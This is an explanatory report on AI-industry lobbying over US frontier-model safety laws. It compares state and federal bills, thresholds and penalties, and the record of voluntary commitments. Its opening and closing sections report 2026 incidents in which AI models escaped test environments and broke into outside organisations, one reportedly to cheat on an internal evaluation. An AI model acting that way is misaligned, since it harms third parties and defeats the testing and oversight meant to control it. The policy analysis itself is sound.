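# Industry Lobbying on Mandatory AI Safety Rules: The Case for Narrow Regulation and the Case Against Industry Influence

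## What is the dispute, and who takes part in it?

Since 2023, US lawmakers have proposed a series of bills that would require the companies building the most capable AI systems to take safety measures. Those companies, their investors and their trade groups have lobbied on the bills throughout. Some have tried to stop the bills, some have backed them, and most have tried to change their text. Defenders of this lobbying argue that lawmakers need the companies' knowledge to write rules that work. Critics argue that the companies use their access to remove or delay protections the public needs.

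The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators need a measurable way to define these models in law, and they have mostly chosen the computing power used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Utah bill that failed in 2026 used the same threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains. Computing power is a rough proxy for capability, but a company knows how much it used before anyone has tested the model.

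These bills address severe harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with international and industry frameworks. All six bills cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. Most also cover the loss of human control over the system itself. The threshold for a "catastrophic" risk is typically 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Deepfakes, biased hiring software and children's use of chatbots mostly fall under other bills. One trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025.

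Loss of control sounded more speculative before the summer of 2026. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. A break-in is far less serious than fifty deaths, but it is the sort of behavior the bills' drafters had in mind.

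Much of the dispute concerns the difference between mandatory safeguards and voluntary commitments. A mandatory safeguard is a measure that the law requires a developer to take, with a penalty for failing to do so. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law enforces. The clearest recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duty.

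The accord is stricter on outside audits than California's SB 53, the first state law on frontier models, which leaves such audits optional and only requires a developer to disclose whether it used one. But a signatory that dismisses its auditor has only broken a promise, while a large developer in California that hides a critical safety incident has broken the law.

### What counts as lobbying

The companies in this dispute do much more than lobby in the everyday sense of paying a representative to talk to a legislator. It helps to distinguish their activities because they leave different evidence and raise different concerns.

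Meetings are the most familiar form of lobbying. In the first week of June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders and the company published a blueprint for a federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint. Companies also write legislation. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to lawmakers in the autumn of 2026, and *Politico* published a leaked copy. Hashim (2026) examined the bill section by section in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

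Public comments are easier to trace. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, Google and OpenAI argued for federal preemption, a national law that would override state laws on the same matter. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favors stricter rules, has compiled these positions by company.

Trade groups speak for many companies, which makes it harder to tell what each company wanted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which counts Meta among its members, urged New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law. It also asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

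Election advertising is aimed at voters and is legally separate from lobbying in the US, but this report includes it because it also affects officials. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. In 2026 super PACs with ties to OpenAI's investors spent heavily against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress, while groups backed by Anthropic spent heavily to support him. Molly White, a researcher quoted in WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, thought that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on the final rules and that the spending was meant to warn other candidates.

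### Oppose, shape, support

A developer can oppose a bill, try to shape it, or support it, and California's SB 1047 drew all three responses in 2024. The bill would have required companies training the most expensive models to take safety precautions. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that only a clear federal framework would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Anthropic tried to shape the bill. After it raised objections, legislators softened key provisions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill, writing that California should probably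 pass it.

These labels describe a company's stance on one text at one moment, and a company may hold all three at once. OpenAI did so in July 2026. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (support), listed the elements that other states should copy (shaping), and objected to any move by states into national security judgments or highly technical reviews of models (opposition).

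Anthropic's record is similarly mixed. In 2025 it fought a federal attempt to freeze state AI laws, but its own 2026 draft bill would displace the main state laws on frontier models. The company can reply that it has only objected to preempting state laws without adequate federal safeguards, which is how it described the aims of a political group it funds. The draft's critics disputed that its safeguards were adequate.

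Companies that support an AI bill are not always supporting stricter rules. In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm against developers that had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026).

### The main actors

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has changed its public position the most. It favored licensing in 2023, lobbied against California's bills in 2024 and 2025, and by September 2026 was asking Congress for mandatory national rules. Lehane now lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against it before it passed.

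Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has long presented itself as the developer most willing to accept regulation. Safety advocates who had believed this were among the harshest critics of its draft bill. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the bill's preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised a revision.

Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047 and both favor preemption. In Europe, Google DeepMind lobbied against classifying general-purpose models as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, and Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems, whose components anyone may download. Both companies now fund super PACs active in state politics. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, has kept a lower profile. It lets a federal testing center evaluate its models before release. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump.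 Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting on the accord but did not sign.

Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm and another OpenAI investor. Together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, it supplies most of the money for Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes policies it regards as stifling innovation and wants national standards instead of state ones.

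The trade groups include NetChoice, which represents large internet companies and often sues to block state internet laws, and the Chamber of Progress, a center-left group backed by technology companies. Another trade group, CCIA, has made the most sustained public case for a single national standard. General business lobbies also take part. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto of SB 1047, calling the bill premature.

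Small nonprofits such as Encode and the Secure AI Project lobby on the other side, with far less money. Both sponsored SB 53, which in California means they worked on the bill with its author and campaigned for it.

The Trump administration has mostly opposed mandatory rules, including those that Republicans write. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's frontier AI bill, which died in the Senate. When technology executives called for more oversight in September, Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a conspiracy, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. Yet the administration has intervened in the industry itself, using export controls in June to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

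### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

CSIS and Broadband Breakfast supply most of the dates for laws and federal orders.

- May 16, 2023: Altman proposes to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems, as reported in PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023).
- May 2024: Leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary.
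- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- May 2025: Altman tells senators that he wants "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", a change of tone that Fortune (2025) set against the testimony of 2023.
- July 1, 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act the same month.
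- March 20, 2026: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, which makes outside audits compulsory. On July 23 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- September 2026: OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules on September 9. Six companies sign the voluntary accord on September 29.
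- November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress. Trahan proposes to rewrite the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive it. On November 30 Amodei publishes an outline for legislation that would let the government block unsafe models, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* collects objections that it is too weak.
- December 4, 2026: Congress has several proposals before it and no consensus on which ideas belong in a final law, or on preemption, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

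### The two cases

By late 2026, few participants were arguing against all regulation. The dispute was about what to infer when a company asks for a narrower rule. This is hard to judge because a rule can be both sensible and self-serving. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's request for stricter rules in California might protect the public and might also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

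Supporters of narrow regulation argue that nobody can yet write into law a reliable test that separates a safe frontier model from a dangerous one, and that many of the people best placed to try work for the developers. In their view, lobbying is how legislators learn where to draw the lines. Without that expertise, legislators risk repeating the fault that Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, found in SB 1047. He complained that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology in a way that left providers unable to know what they were supposed to do, as Myrow reported in *California could be the first state to require standards* (2024). Supporters say such rules produce legal fees without improving safety, and small firms are least able to pay them. Because the gravest dangers come from a handful of rich laboratories, they argue, the law can cover only those laboratories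 and leave startups and most researchers alone, as Lehane proposes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Questions that depend on classified information can go to federal experts. Supporters also argue that a limited law protects more people than a sweeping bill that a governor vetoes, and that narrow rules are more likely to pass. CSIS found that states enacted the modest bills, which followed industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed.

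Critics of industry influence start from the fact that developers pay for safeguards, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone else. A company that considers only its own accounts will therefore want fewer safeguards than the public should. The stakes are very high by the industry's own estimates; Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes really badly at one in four. Lawmakers value developers' expertise but cannot easily check or correct their advice, because most of the evidence is held inside the companies. Companies also spend money to give that advice more influence. Even a company that supports regulation may give up little by doing so. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, a well-funded laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller rival would have to build a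 department to comply. Voluntary promises are not an adequate substitute for rules, since a company can abandon them when they become expensive. Too little regulation is also the harder mistake to undo, because a legislature can repeal a rule that turns out to be too heavy but cannot reverse mass deaths that a missing rule would have prevented.

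## What makes a safety rule narrowly tailored?

Almost everyone who lobbies on these bills says the rules should be narrow, but they can mean quite different things by "narrow". A legislator drafting a safety rule makes at least six choices, and can make one of them narrow and the others broad.

The most visible choice is which companies the rule covers. The drafter also decides which harms count and what a covered company must do about them: publish a document, test a model, submit to an outside audit, or get permission before release. These duties differ greatly in burden, since publishing a document takes staff time, whereas a permission requirement can keep a product off the market. The rule also sets when the state may step in, which might be after a disaster, after a broken promise, or before anyone outside the company has used the model. Finally, the drafter chooses who judges whether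 a model is safe enough, which could be the company, a private auditor, an official or a court, and how large the penalty is.

A few words often determine who decides, so the choice is easy to miss. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same sentence, but requires the regulator to agree to the alternative schedule.

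When companies ask for narrow rules, they often mean rules that cover few companies, as Lehane does in proposing a law for a handful of rich laboratories. The White House's "minimally burdensome" standard concerns how much a rule requires of the companies it covers. Others would regulate only the uses of AI, not its development. A legislator could accept any one of these requests and reject the rest.

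### The phrase in constitutional law

The term "narrowly tailored" comes from US constitutional law. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and burdens no more speech than that interest requires. The test compares a rule with its purpose, so a broad rule can pass if its purpose is broad. Lobbyists seldom mention that judges may also treat a law that leaves out much of the problem as a sign that it does not really serve its stated purpose.

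This matters for AI safety because most of the enacted rules require companies to publish information, and a government can burden speech by compelling it as well as by forbidding it. Courts are fairly lenient about compelled statements of fact, but much less so about compelled opinions. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if they reasonably relate to preventing deception and do not impose an undue burden. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

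SB 53 requires developers to disclose plain facts, such as a model's release date and supported languages. It also requires a summary of the catastrophic risks that a company sees in its own model, which is closer to a judgment. A company could argue that the state is forcing it to take a position on a disputed scientific question. Several features of the statute would help California answer that argument. The developer writes its safety framework in its own words, may redact trade secrets, and sends its assessments of internal use to a state office in confidence instead of publishing them.

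The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses the phrase "narrowly tailored", but to limit companies. A developer may impose confidentiality rules on the outside experts who examine it only if those rules are narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information.

### The laws and bills compared

The three state laws share most of their wording. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's definitions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definitions.

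Three federal proposals date from November and December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026). That comparison does not give thresholds or penalties, so those cells contain a dash, but the bills may still include them.

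| Law or bill | Companies covered | Harms that count | Main duties | When government may step in | Who judges safety | Highest civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | After a violation, by suing | The developer | $1 million per violation |
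| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, registration, and no whistleblower section | After a violation | The developer; a state office may add reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As in California | As in California | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly third-party audit | After a violation | The developer; an auditor checks compliance | $1 million, then $3 million |
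| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Models above 10^26; higher tiers by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Same amounts, but help with cyber weapons also counts | Framework, yearly audit, 72-hour reports; continuous outside assessment for the largest developers | Before harm, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Licensed verifiers; Secretary of Commerce | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
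| FRONTIER Act, revised | – | – | Outside evaluation; no binding federal safety standards | When a model is dangerous | Independent verifiers; a Commerce regulator | – |
| MONITOR Act | – | – | Obtain approval before release | Before release | Independent verifiers; a Commerce regulator | – |
| SAFE AI Act draft | – | – | Meet government safety standards; admit government evaluators | Before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators; Secretary of Commerce | – |

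The July FRONTIER Act has two upper tiers. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million over 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

The licensed federal verifier examines only the very large developers, but it must answer a harder question than the Illinois auditor: whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, including by following its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass by following it faithfully.

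### A worked example

Suppose a developer earns $600 million a year, has spent a little over $1 billion on AI in three years, and has just trained a model above 10^26 operations. Tests before release show that the model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, and that the attack would probably cause $400 million in damage.

Under California's SB 53, this company is a large frontier developer, so every duty in the law applies to it. But the finding falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk because the damage is below $1 billion and because the attacker is human. SB 53 counts expert-level help only with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and counts a cyberattack only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. The developer may therefore release the model. It must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, but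 that summary could omit the cyberattack finding and still be truthful.

The developer's own safety framework might still prevent the release. If the company had promised to hold back a model with this level of cyber capability, breaking the promise could cost it up to $1 million. Even this penalty is uncertain, because the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and a lawyer could argue that a promise about smaller harms isn't part of the framework.

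The same definitions produce the same result in New York and Illinois. The developer would have to register in both states, and New York's regulator could write rules requiring more reporting. Starting in 2028, an Illinois auditor would check whether the company had followed the statute, but not whether the release was wise.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, help with a cyber weapon can count as a catastrophic risk if the help is not publicly available. That removes one of the two obstacles, but the expected damage of $400 million is still too low. The developer is "large", so it needs a framework and a yearly audit, but its revenue is far below the level at which a verifier would examine it. If the expected damage rose to $1.1 billion, the risk would still not be catastrophic under California's rules, because a person directs the attack. It would be catastrophic under the federal bill, and the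 Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model if the danger was imminent.

The later proposals give the government more room to act. The MONITOR Act, if it covers this developer, would bar the sale of the model without approval, whatever the damage estimate. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators working inside the company would test the model before release and could well find the problem. The Secretary could then block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, a standard not clearly tied to the $1 billion threshold. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, though that may not cover a criminal's deliberate use of the model. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

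Whether the revised FRONTIER Act is narrowly tailored depends on wording that was not yet public in late November. Representative Trahan had released a summary on November 19 but no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

A defender of the state laws can fairly reply that those laws address catastrophes and other laws cover ordinary hacking. Under SB 53, the new duties add to existing law rather than replace it. But existing law mostly applies after an attack. Before an attack, only the company would know what its tests had found, and none of the three enacted laws would require it to tell anyone.

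The damage threshold is also harder to apply than it looks. The statutory test is whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, so an attack that would probably cost $400 million might still qualify if there were a real chance of its costing more than $1 billion. The developer makes that estimate and may leave out any fall in share prices, since all three states exclude lost equity value from property damage.

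Definitions like these can exclude real incidents. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody was physically hurt. The state laws count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in would probably not have been reportable on that ground. The July FRONTIER Act would make loss of control reportable even if it causes no death or injury.

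Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

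### Below the compute line

The 10^26 training-compute threshold in the three state laws and the July FRONTIER Act covers both original training and later fine-tuning. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders cannot reliably tell which models these laws cover.

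Most of SB 53 would not apply to a Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic would not have to publish a report on the model, apply its safety framework to it, or tell the state about the risks of using it internally. If the model caused a critical safety incident, the statute would encourage Anthropic to report the incident but would not require it.

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who "has trained" a model above the compute threshold, so Anthropic would remain one if it had ever trained such a model. It would still have to publish a framework for its frontier models and could not mislead the public about their catastrophic risks. The whistleblower chapter, however, applies to any foundation model, regardless of the compute used to train it. Anthropic therefore could not lawfully retaliate against an employee responsible for safety who reported a grave danger from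 a smaller Claude model.

Less survives in New York and Illinois. New York's amended law has no whistleblower section, and its registration duty applies only to a large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model. Illinois protects whistleblowers, but only when they report dangers tied to frontier models. Its definition of a frontier developer is also in the present tense, covering a person who "trains" such a model, so a company that had stopped training above 10^26 operations could argue that the law no longer covers it at all.

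Anthropic may well keep publishing the same reports for its smaller models, but it would be doing so voluntarily, although most readers of SB 53 would assume the law requires them.

The compute threshold may also come to cover too many models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Those projections are compatible with Kaplan's statement, because better training methods let a developer reach a given capability with less computing, while growing budgets allow more models to exceed a fixed threshold. By 2030 the law could cover scores of unremarkable models and miss a dangerous one trained efficiently.

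California's legislators anticipated some of this. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The July FRONTIER Act lets a federal official change the thresholds directly. The House text allows only increases, even though the official must take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would normally justify a lower compute threshold.

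The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September, would set an initial threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual figure, and have an official adjust it yearly, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The EU also has a lower threshold, and CSIS notes that EU regulators can designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk.

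### Revenue, spending or capability

A revenue test would not have exempted the smaller Claude models, provided it covered everything a high-revenue company builds. Revenue is also easy to verify, and a revenue threshold spares startups the paperwork. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, and a laboratory can build something dangerous before it has sold anything.

Which developers a rule covers depends on how it counts revenue and spending. A laboratory with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years would be large under California's law but not under the July FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. A second laboratory, with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over the same three years, would be large under the federal bill but not in California. A third, with $2 billion in spending and no revenue, would be large under neither,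 because the federal bill requires revenue as well as spending. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. It would cover the third laboratory only if more than $1 billion of its spending fell in a single year.

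A capability test comes closest to addressing the real concern, whether a model can help build a weapon or escape control. But nobody knows whether the rule applies until someone has tested the model, and a careless tester may miss capabilities that a skilled one would find. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Both criteria favor thresholds based on money over capability tests, and the second now also counts against thresholds based on computing power.

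A legislature can combine criteria, using money to decide which companies must test their models and the results to decide what happens next. The state laws already work somewhat like this, since each covered developer must define the capability thresholds at which its precautions begin. But the developer sets those thresholds itself, and the compute cutoff limits which models it has to test. California could fix much of the second problem by applying the wider definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter to the rest of the law. Large companies would then have to write reports on some harmless models too, though many of them already publish such reports.

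### Narrow and strict, broad and weak

The emergency power in the July FRONTIER Act is narrow in almost every respect. It applies only to frontier models, and only when the Secretary of Commerce makes a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. Yet the order can halt a model's development, its release and even its use inside the company. A willful violation is a crime, and defying an order costs up to $10 million a day, so the developer in the example above could lose a year's revenue in 60 days.

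SB 53's broadest duty is much weaker. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. For a developer below $500 million in revenue, the report needs little more than a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The statute sets no fine if that developer fails to publish, because its civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. New York and Illinois copied the duty and also set no fine for smaller developers that fail to publish.

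## Do the safeguards have to be mandatory?

The case against industry influence rests on the assumption that developers would not adopt the needed protections unless required to. If they would, defeating a bill does the public relatively little harm, and a public promise could secure the same protections with less legal work.

### Why a company might skip safeguards it favors

Even sincere executives may do too little, because safeguards take time and money that a rival may decline to spend. Suppose two companies each decide whether to pay for safeguards. The numbers show how well each company does by its own standards, and higher is better.

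| | Company B pays | Company B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A pays** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| **Company A skips** | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B pays, A gets 5 by paying and 6 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 2 by paying and 3 by skipping. So whatever B does, A does better by skipping. B faces the same numbers, so both skip and each gets 3, although each would get 5 if both paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

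A law that binds both companies raises each of them from 3 points to 5, so even a purely selfish company can sincerely ask for regulation. Skipping the safeguards always gains a company one point, so the law needs an expected penalty of more than one point. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the fine has to be more than two. Companies also have a less admirable reason to lobby, since A's best result in the table, 6 points, comes under a law that binds B and exempts A.

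Now suppose B is a foreign company that the law cannot reach. A must adopt the safeguards, B skips them, and A gets 2. Without the law A would have had 3, so a company that favored a rule for both now has reason to oppose it, without hypocrisy. OpenAI made roughly this argument when it cited Chinese competition in its 2024 letter against SB 1047, though the federal framework it preferred would not bind Chinese laboratories at home either. A government can partly offset A's disadvantage by applying its rules to everyone who sells in its market, as the EU does. The table also covers only the two companies, and a rule that leaves A a point worse off may still be worth having if it protects enough other people.

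The argument assumes that the safeguards are worth their cost, which opponents of particular bills dispute. It also assumes that the companies choose only once, but rivals who meet repeatedly can each agree to pay for safeguards as long as the other does. Cheating then gains a company one point now and loses it two points in every later round, so a company does at least as well by keeping the agreement if each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before. But each company has to be able to see what the other is doing, and the agreement collapses if one of them expects the next round to settle the race.

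Finally, some safeguards benefit a company enough to justify their cost. A laboratory has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its models, for example. The premise that companies need forcing might therefore be true of only some safeguards.

### What happened to earlier promises

The most careful evidence concerns eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. They covered areas such as adversarial testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest with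 their coauthors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

A low score does not prove a broken promise, because a company got a zero whenever the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Most of the commitments did not oblige anyone to publish anything. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, and they have decent reasons to keep quiet about their locks. (Wang and colleagues also print an average of 22.9%, but their company scores work out to 17%.)

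Companies averaged 34% on the commitment to offer bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and eight of the 16 scored zero. Secrecy is a poor explanation for these scores, because a bounty attracts no reports if nobody has heard of it. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. This is roughly what one would expect if companies did what was profitable and were slower to do the rest. It is unclear how much any of them changed because of the commitments.

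The commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had broken at least part of the promise. When *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) appeared late that year, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published a framework.

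The twelve frameworks that companies did publish commit them to rather little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers concede that these are harsh standards for a young field. But they also calculated that a framework combining the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by adopting commitments its rivals have already made.

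Many of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for the most important decisions, such as whether to pause development. The scores also cover only what companies wrote down, and companies can fall short of it. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. SB 53 now makes large developers follow their frameworks, which helps, but the risk of a fine for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to word those promises loosely.

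Some of the strongest promises have since been weakened or dropped. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated in this way from pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic's C+ was the best grade, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades deserve some caution because the institute campaigns for binding rules and one of the seven graders runs Encode, which sponsored SB 53.

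The retreat from pausing is easier to confirm, at least for Anthropic, which published its reasons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not have adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

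The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with conditional ones. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their precautions and delay its own models until it has done so. It makes a similar promise if it has a clear lead.

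This is the repeated bargain from the payoff table, and it has the same difficulty. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold. It also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the pledge because of a competitive loss it expected but had not yet suffered. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases. It also argues that outside bodies should govern all the relevant developers, ideally under national regulation, which is a very clear statement from a developer that voluntary restraint has limits.

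### The containment failures of 2026

The summer's incidents raised the more basic question of whether developers could keep their own models inside a test. OpenAI's models were active in Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

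Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On July 30 it announced that Claude models had broken into three organizations, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The earliest case dated from April, and two of the three organizations had not noticed. Infosecurity Magazine later put Anthropic's total at four. In early August Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its own models. It had learned of it from Irregular, an outside testing company whose configuration error had given the model internet access.

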